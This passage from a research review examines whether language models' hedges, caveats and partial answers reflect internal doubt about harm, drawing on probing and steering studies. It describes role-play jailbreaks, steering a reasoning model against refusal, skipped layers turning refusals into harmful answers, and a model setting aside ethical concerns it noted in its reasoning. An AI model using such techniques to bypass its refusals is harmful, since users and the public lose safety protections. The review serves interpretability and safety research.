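Neither experiment shows what ordinary users see, because the researchers prompted or altered the models. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) instead counted the hedges that five open models produced unprompted. Each of 142 factual questions had a complete version and a version missing a key detail. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

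Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so a hedge is some evidence that an answer is wrong. But only about 200 of the 1,169 attempted answers were hedged, and three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge.

The AUROC combines these facts in one number. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer sounds more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counted as half. Models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. If answers are simply hedged or unhedged, this gives

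AUROC = 0.5 + (0.247 − 0.111)/2 ≈ 0.57

Sadi and colleagues report 0.56 on their three-level scale, where 0.5 is what guessing would achieve.

Models hedged their wrong answers only slightly more often when the question was incomplete (27.3%) than when it was complete (22.3%), a difference that could easily be chance. Yet the same models asked for the missing detail, or otherwise declined to answer, in 33.7% of the incomplete cases and under 2% of the complete ones. Ambiguity therefore affected clarifying questions much more than hedging words, which is a good reason to analyse the forms of hedged answer separately.

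The comparison may understate how well hedges track missing information because it excluded questions that prompted a request for clarification. Those were probably the questions where information was most obviously missing.

A model can also answer confidently when its activations contain evidence that the question is ambiguous or the answer is wrong. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) found that as few as one neuron can indicate that a question is ambiguous, even though models often answer such questions confidently. Changing these neurons shifted models from answering to abstaining. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found a similar gap in small models, which reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. Probes of their activations separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC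 of 0.6 to 0.8, on questions where the stated confidence was close to useless.

### When uncertainty makes a model hold back

The best evidence from factual questions for something like the uncertainty explanation is about when models decline to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 questions with four possible answers, then repeated them with a fifth option for declining to answer. GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted whether it would decline in the second. An increase of 0.1 in confidence lowered the chance of declining by about 12 percentage points. Confidence was a far better predictor than the difficulty or wording of the question, though it left most of the variation unexplained.

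The researchers then steered Gemma 3 27B along a direction for confidence. The model declined 66.5% of the questions when pushed hardest towards low confidence and 7.0% when pushed hardest towards high confidence. However, they built the direction by comparing questions with a large and a small gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and in the fifth option, so the direction may partly represent a preference for the fifth option. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports a related effect in Gemma 4 31B, where lowering a component specific to stated confidence made the model abstain more.

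These results make it plausible that a model could withhold part of an answer because of internal doubt. They don't show that models do this when the doubt is about harm, and choosing option 5 is much simpler than writing a general account of electrical ignition.

### From facts to harm

Researchers can check a hedged factual answer against the truth, but hedges about harm have no comparable standard. Researchers can look up when McDonald's sold its millionth burger, but they usually can't find out what the firework user did with the figures. Even if they could, the right reply would depend partly on policy, and two developers could reasonably choose different limits for the same user. Researchers could study whether hedges follow a developer's policy, or how often people judge a request to be dangerous, but neither is the same as checking an answer against a fact.

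The internal mechanisms may differ too. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares refusals due to ignorance with refusals due to safety, using 213 sets of matched questions. One template is a question about how to find a person's phone number. If the person is fictional, the model can't know the number, and if the person is real and private, the model shouldn't help. Each question has a similar version that the model should answer.

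The directions for the two kinds of refusal were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. A probe trained on safety refusals was 80% to 86% accurate on refusals due to ignorance, but a probe trained on ignorance refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. The two kinds diverged most in the last layers, where ignorance refusals were associated with words like "presently" and safety refusals with words like "illegal" and "privacy".

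Part of the imbalance may come from the questions, since a probe can learn to spot fictional names, which doesn't help with safety questions. The researchers also kept only questions that all six of their model versions refused or answered as intended, which excludes most borderline cases. The shared part could be little more than a common way to begin a refusal. Still, the weak transfer is a reason not to use a detector of factual doubt to look for doubt about harm.

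Severity can also affect wording in different ways. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a study by Jackson and colleagues in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious. In contrast, GPT-4 Turbo's medical disclaimers became more common as mammograms looked more suspicious. The tasks differ too much for a firm conclusion, but the results don't suggest that expressions of uncertainty and warnings rise and fall together.

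Sadi and colleagues also tested how often their five models gave warnings, using 50 harmless questions about safety. Between 89.6% and 99.2% of the answers contained a caveat, depending on how users described themselves, and claiming to be a physician or a researcher didn't reduce the rate significantly. The questions may partly explain what looks like a fixed habit, since one asked why you should never mix bleach and ammonia, which is hard to answer without a warning.

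A model's wording is weak evidence of its internal uncertainty, and this applies to questions about harm as well as facts. Models often sound sure even when their answers vary widely, and researchers can change how doubtful an answer sounds by changing the model's activations. The tone of an answer about fireworks, whether cautious or confident, therefore doesn't show how sure the model is about the user.

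A direction that produces "I'm not sure" may not also produce warnings or missing figures. The link between factual hedges and errors also gives us no reason to expect safety hedges to track doubt about harm. The weakness of that link isn't evidence against the uncertainty explanation, because a model could express doubt about facts poorly and still act on doubt about harm.

A model can also hedge on a dual-use request partly because it is unsure of the facts. For example, it might leave out the ignition energy because it doesn't know the figure. Researchers could check by asking for it many times in a plainly harmless setting, such as a question from a licensed display company, and measuring how much the answers vary. If the model gives the same correct figure every time, ignorance can't explain why it left the figure out.

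## What happens when internal states are changed

Experiments that change a model's activations have mostly measured refusals or hedges about facts. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) comes closest to a causal test of a response between full help and refusal, the clarifying question. However, the requests in that study aren't dual-use, and most could at worst produce a badly judged message to a friend.

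### Six models and an awkward request

The relevant part of the study has 100 requests, each with a base version and a pressured version. For example, one base version asks the model to comfort a friend whose father has just died, and the pressured version adds an instruction to be excessively cheerful and playful. Six models answered both versions of each request, then labelled one another's replies without knowing which model had written them. Each reply's final label was the one the other five models chose most often.

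The label "derail" covers replies that ask for clarification, drift off the task or fit none of the other labels. The table gives the number of replies out of 100.

| Model | Base: derail | Base: full answer | Pressured: full answer | Pressured: answer that disowns the content | Pressured: refusal with alternative | Pressured: flat refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 60 | 35 | 3 | 6 | 91 | 0 |
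| Llama 3.3 70B | 42 | 57 | 46 | 30 | 12 | 11 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 93 | 10 | 1 | 89 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 95 | 41 | 17 | 41 | 0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 2 | 96 | 26 | 13 | 61 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 100 | 66 | 11 | 23 | 0 |

No pressured request led to a derail in any model. The added instruction gives a model more reason for concern, but it also makes the request more specific. Llama and Opus stopped asking questions even though the request had become worse, so they had probably been asking because it was unclear what the user wanted, such as a text message or a few words to say in person, and not because of possible harm. Doubt about the user's attitude could also have contributed, since the pressured version removes that too.

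Only two of the 600 pressured replies received the label for partial compliance, meaning a deliberately incomplete answer. The label was similarly rare in Zheng and colleagues' tests.

Another set of requests produced partial answers of a kind. The base versions ask for personal advice, such as whether to phone a former partner, and the pressured versions ask the model to show its reasoning step by step. GPT-5 declined to show its reasoning but still gave the advice in 99 of 100 cases, and the other five models never did this. Jalal-Kamali notes that the label for this behaviour came from reading GPT-5's replies, which made the behaviour more likely to be found in that model. Even so, doubt about harm would be unlikely to produce the same omission in 99 of 100 harmless conversations, whereas a rule against revealing reasoning would produce it. This is therefore a clear example of a partial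 answer that fits the category explanation.

### Reading the response before the first word

Llama was suitable for a closer look because its replies split almost evenly between derails and other replies, and because its weights are public. For each base request, Jalal-Kamali recorded the residual stream at the last token before the reply and trained probes to separate the 42 derails from the other 58 replies. From layer 16 onward, the probes' accuracy on requests they weren't trained on was higher than in all 200 runs with shuffled labels.

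Guessing would give a balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two groups, of 0.5. Balanced accuracy was 0.63 at the first layer and between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 onward. The peak, 0.866, is roughly equivalent to classifying 36 of the 42 derails and 50 of the 58 other replies correctly.

To check whether the probe was just detecting vague prompts, Jalal-Kamali trained the same kind of probe on the activations of Llama 3.2 1B, a much smaller model that had written none of the replies. That probe reached 0.72. The wording of the prompts therefore explains a good part of the result, and the larger model's activations add about 14 points. Those points may not all reflect the larger model's upcoming response, because its activations also encode more detail about the prompt. A large open model that rarely asks questions would be a fairer control.

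The form of Llama's reply seems to be largely settled before it writes anything. The original replies came from a commercial service that picks words partly at random. When Jalal-Kamali ran 50 of the requests on a separate copy of the model that always picked the most likely word, 48 of the replies received the same label as before.

### Adding and removing the direction

Jalal-Kamali then used half of the requests to compute a difference-of-means direction between derails and other replies at layer 40 of 80, and added multiples of this direction at every token while Llama answered the other half.

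| Strength of the push | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | +3 | +6 | +12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derails | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

The rate rose at every step, and the replies stayed fluent. At the strongest positive setting, Llama asked several questions at once. The activations at that layer have a typical length of 12.1, so the strongest push is about as large as the activation itself. The pushes of 3 in either direction are better evidence of how the model normally works, and they changed the rate by 24 and 10 points.

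Removing the direction from every layer tested whether the behaviour depends on it. The experiment ran twice, with the two halves of the requests swapping roles for the second run.

| Requests tested | Derails with no change | Direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 21 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 19 of 50 |
| Second half | 23 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 23 of 50 |

Removing a random direction changed the text of most replies but hardly changed the number of derails. The directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82, so they are largely the same. Some derails remained, so the model can also produce them in another way.

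### What the direction could represent

These results show that a response between help and refusal can depend on an internal state that exists before the reply begins, but they don't show that this state is doubt about harm. Nothing in a request to comfort a bereaved friend suggests harm, and the direction could equally represent missing detail, a general readiness to ask questions, or a plan already made to ask one.

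The labels used to derive the direction are also imprecise. The judges' agreement was only 0.53 on the base requests, compared with 0.89 on the pressured ones, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Off-task replies and clarifying questions both get the "derail" label, so the direction may partly capture confusion about the task.

The random control is weaker evidence than it looks. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) points out that a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is nearly at right angles to anything meaningful. If a chosen direction has a larger effect than a random one, general disturbance can't explain the difference, but a related concept still could. The paper tested a direction in Qwen3 14B meant to reduce sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. For a fair comparison, it scaled every direction to change the model's predictions on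 neutral prompts by the same amount.

Luo and colleagues compared the original direction with 320 random ones, and none matched it. They then rebuilt the direction 320 times after randomly swapping the two sides of its training pairs. Four of the rebuilt directions beat the original, enough for it to fail the standard they had set in advance. But a quarter of the rebuilt directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the original, and the four that beat it were all above 0.8. The swapping had left much of the original direction in place, so the failure doesn't show that the direction represents the wrong thing.

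For Llama's questions, a more useful comparison would be with directions built for specific rival explanations. In a simpler test, researchers could remove the existing direction while Llama answers two sets of requests, one with a plain purpose but missing technical details and the other with complete details but an unclear purpose. If removing the direction stops the questions only in the set with missing details, the direction has little to do with harm.

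### A concern that stays in the reasoning

Jalal-Kamali also looked for concerns that a model registers but leaves out of its reply. In a third set of requests, the user wants practical help, for example after missing an important deadline at work, and the pressured versions add an instruction to leave ethics out. DeepSeek-R1 put ethical considerations ahead of tactics in 57 of 100 replies without that instruction, but never resisted the instruction when it was included.

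The other five models then read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning in the 100 pressured cases. DeepSeek-R1 raised the excluded concern in 83 cases, but set it aside every time and never objected. Of its final replies, 89 contained no ethical content and 10 presented ethical content as strategy, such as advising the user to be honest to protect their reputation.

This resembles the version of the conflict explanation in which a judgement doesn't appear in the text. But many of the 83 traces may just restate the instruction, which mentions the concern. The judges were told to count a trace as raising the concern even if the model only noted that the user didn't want ethics discussed. The warnings in Mao and colleagues' study are better evidence because no instruction there mentioned the risk.

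### Building a hedge from two signals

*SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) studies models that save computation by skipping layers, and one of its experiments produced something very like a hedged answer. Li and Harris ran a model on a harmless request for a tutorial to help developers find and fix login weaknesses, and on a matching harmful request for a tutorial aimed at attackers. They then copied the residual stream at the harmful request's last token, at layer 16, into the run with the harmless request, leaving everything else the same.

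Without the change, the model began the tutorial. With it, the reply opened with "I am not capable of providing tutorials" and then offered a general outline for developers, but never switched to helping attackers. Copying the harmless request's own state back in reproduced the original answer exactly, and a random state of the same size didn't produce the refusal-like opening.

GPT-5's firework reply also combined a refusal with general help, so the result makes the conflict explanation more plausible. If one part of the residual stream carries a refusal signal while the rest represents a harmless task, the reply can contain both a refusal and help. But the researchers created this conflict themselves, and they report only one pair of requests. The copied state also contains much more than a refusal signal. Copying in the state of a harmless request on another subject would be a useful control,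 because it would test whether any mismatch produces a hedged reply.

The reason stated in the reply was a lack of ability, but the actual cause was the internal state associated with a harmful request. A judge sorting replies by their stated reason, as Weidener and colleagues' judges did, would probably have recorded this one as inability and missed the connection with harm.

Li and Harris also found evidence that a model can recognise a request as harmful and still answer it. A probe at layer 16 separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.946. Yet 62 of 200 harmful requests scored as dangerous at layer 20 and still received a harmful answer. Skipping one later layer turned six refusals into harmful answers and left 170 unchanged. The later layers therefore help turn recognition of harm into refusal, and a hedge could arise if they did so only partly. The judges labelled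 replies only as safe or unsafe, so the experiment can't show whether that happens.

Kwon, Lim and colleagues worked from the opposite side and added help to a refusal. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, gave models the same harmful requests under two instructions. One asked for a bare refusal, and the other for a refusal with a reason and a safe alternative. The average difference in activations gave them an "alternative" direction, from which they removed any overlap with the refusal direction. During a reply, they add both directions but gradually weaken refusal and strengthen the alternative:

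refusal strength = starting value × (1 − √(i/T))

alternative strength = starting value × (1 + √(i/T))

Here i is the number of tokens written so far and T is the maximum length. When i is a quarter of T, refusal has fallen to half its starting strength and the alternative has risen to one and a half times its starting strength.

Kwon and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B offered more safe alternatives to harmful requests after their internal states were changed. Since the requests were the same under both instructions, the direction mostly captures how the model was told to reply. A change of style is therefore enough to turn a bare refusal into a hedged one, and the model doesn't have to become less sure that the request is harmful. This doesn't show whether models produce their own hedges the same way.

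### One prompt with two outcomes

Chance had little effect on the form of the reply for most of Jalal-Kamali's requests, but it matters a great deal for some requests. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 replies from each of three models to a single harmful request, set inside a role-play meant to get around safety training. Each model complied in some replies and refused in others.

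The activations before the reply don't vary between runs, so the researchers trained probes on the activations at the first, third, fifth and tenth tokens of the reply. These probes predicted the outcome well in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They did worse in Mistral 7B, although its outcomes were too unbalanced for a firm conclusion.

With a fixed prompt, the words written so far fully determine the activations. If a reply that starts with "I cannot" usually ends in refusal, a probe can predict the refusal from those opening words, even if the activations contain no hidden decision. The right baseline would be a classifier given only those words.

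*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) examined requests that models sometimes answered and sometimes refused. The outcome often became predictable after the first sentence of the reasoning that the model writes before answering. For one request about a crime, the model complied in all 15 continuations when that sentence was about how "someone might" commit it, but consistently refused when the sentence was about someone asking how to commit it.

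Both studies fit the conflict explanation, since near-equal signals to help and to refuse would explain why such a small difference in wording changes the outcome. However, they show conflict producing opposite replies on different runs, while Li and Harris show it producing a mixture within one reply, and only the mixture is a hedged answer. Both sampling studies also sort replies into two groups, which hides any hedges among them.

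### Looking for features of caution

Several studies break activations into sparse features like those Mazzaccara and colleagues used, which could in principle reveal a feature for warnings that is separate from refusal. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that several features that affect refusal also seem related to expressing caution or requiring approval. Some activate on ordinary safety advice, such as cautions about a home remedy. Warnings and refusals may therefore depend on some of the same features, so suppressing a "refusal" feature could also remove caveats.

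*Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) compares insecure code that a model presents directly with the same kind of code under a warning. One feature linked to running code had activation values of 150 to 180 in both cases and below 20 for safe code. This doesn't show that the model processes the two cases identically, as the paper concludes, because both texts contain insecure code and a different feature could register the warning. The result is consistent with the idea that a caveat is added to an answer without changing its content.

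Naming a feature after the text that activates it is risky. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) examines a feature that researchers would naturally label as a disclaimer, since it is most active on phrases like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". Pushing the feature strongly in either direction made disclaimers rarer, even though the label implies that a positive push should preserve them. The strong positive push produced contemplative prose instead. These disclaimers are about being an AI, not about danger, but a feature for safety caveats could be just as misleading to someone who tests only one strength.

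The newest work still doesn't cover hedged answers. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) looks for safety features that a model suppresses when it complies with a harmful request. It sorts prompts into harmless requests, refused requests, and harmful requests that the model successfully answered, with no category for partial answers.

### Where steering fails

Steering with a well-chosen direction doesn't affect every request in the intended way. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions. Steering worked on average, but it moved about a third of the individual answers the wrong way, and that share ranged from 3% to 50% between sets. So even if steering increased hedging on average, the model could hedge less on many requests.

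Braun and colleagues also found that directions computed from 5 to 30 examples change a lot from one sample to the next, while those from 200 to 500 examples are nearly identical. Each of Jalal-Kamali's directions came from 50 requests, of which only about 20 had led to derails, so its stability across halves is reassuring but somewhat surprising. In another comparison by Braun and colleagues, directions for the same behaviour computed from differently worded prompts worked about equally well, even though their cosine similarities were as low as 0.07. There may therefore be many different directions that change hedging.

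In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, which extends this work, Braun (2025) concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents a behaviour. This is a particular problem for hedged answers, which are unlikely to share a single direction. Braun's results suggest checking, before steering, whether the activation differences for individual pairs of examples point in similar directions, because steering is more likely to work when they do.

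In *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), steering a reasoning model against refusal led to 94% compliance when the model could write new reasoning, but only 39% when the researchers kept the original reasoning in place. Steering seems to work mainly by changing the model's reasoning, so an experiment on such a model has to examine the reasoning as well as the reply.

### An experiment that would test harm uncertainty

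A direct test needs an open model that often hedges on dual-use requests, preferably one that doesn't write out its reasoning. Researchers would write several hundred requests for each level of likelihood that the purpose is harmful, across fields such as pyrotechnics, biology and computer security.

Every request should include some information about the user. If only the unclear requests lacked it, the probe could detect its absence instead. The unclear requests could contain conflicting evidence, such as a user who belongs to a display team but wants to avoid the permit office. The severity of the possible harm and whether the request includes all the technical details needed to answer it should also vary independently. Varying the details separately would address the main ambiguity in Jalal-Kamali's experiment.

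The researchers would then ask the model, in separate runs and in many wordings, how likely each user is to intend harm. These judgements matter more than human labels because the research question is about the model's doubt. Requests where people and the model disagree are worth keeping for the final test.

The next task is to find a direction for doubt that isn't a direction for harm. Let p be the probability of a harmful purpose and H(p) its entropy, and suppose that the average activations are

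h(p) = a + b·p + c·H(p)

where a reflects topic and severity, b is the harm signal and c is the doubt signal. Comparing unclear requests with the average of clearly harmless and clearly harmful ones gives

h(0.5) − ½[h(0.1) + h(0.9)] = c·(1 − 0.47) = 0.53c

The harm signal cancels because 0.1 and 0.9 average to 0.5. The signal would remain in an ordinary comparison between unclear and harmless requests. The cancellation fails if the harm signal jumps at some threshold instead of rising evenly, so a separate harm probe should be used to check that the new direction doesn't affect the harm signal.

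With u as the direction scaled to length one, the researchers would replace each request's doubt score with a chosen value m:

h becomes h − (h·u)u + m·u

If the unclear firework request has a doubt score of 5 and settled requests average 1, setting m to 1 gives the firework request the doubt score of an average settled request. Keeping m within the range of scores for real requests avoids changes to the activation that are as large as the activation itself. Researchers should use separate probes to check that doubt changed and that likelihood, severity, topic and missing detail didn't.

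Raising doubt on requests with a clear purpose is the most informative part, because the possible meanings of the direction lead to different predictions at moderate severity.

| What the direction represents | Raised on clearly harmless requests | Raised on clearly harmful requests | Lowered on unclear requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt about harm | Full answers become hedged | Refusals become hedged | Hedges become full answers or refusals |
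| Expected harm | More refusals | Refusals stay | More full answers |
| Missing detail | More questions about details | More questions about details | Fewer questions; omissions stay |
| Vague style | Vaguer wording | Vaguer refusals | Firmer wording; omissions stay |

Only increasing the model's doubt about whether a request is harmful should shift both full answers and refusals towards hedged or partial answers. Increasing a general caution signal would make harmless requests look riskier to the model, but would give it no reason to soften its refusals of harmful ones.

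The controls should include directions for each rival in the table, directions rebuilt from shuffled labels, and random directions. All should disturb the model's predictions on neutral prompts by the same amount, as in Luo and colleagues' study. A direction found with firework requests should also be tested, unchanged, on requests about biology and computer security.

Replies should be labeled more finely than "hedged" or "not hedged". For each request, a subject expert could list the details a full answer would contain and mark the dangerous ones. Reviewers would then record which details appear, whether the reply says it left any out, and whether it includes a warning or a question. A style change that only made the prose vaguer would either leave the dangerous details in place or remove harmless ones along with them.

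The omission may come late in a reply, so the researchers should also intervene partway through. They could give the model the same opening paragraphs each time and change the doubt score only just before the ignition figures would appear.

If hedging didn't change, the intervention might have failed to change the model's doubt. That result would count strongly against the uncertainty explanation only if independent probes and the model's own judgements about the user both showed that its doubt had fallen.
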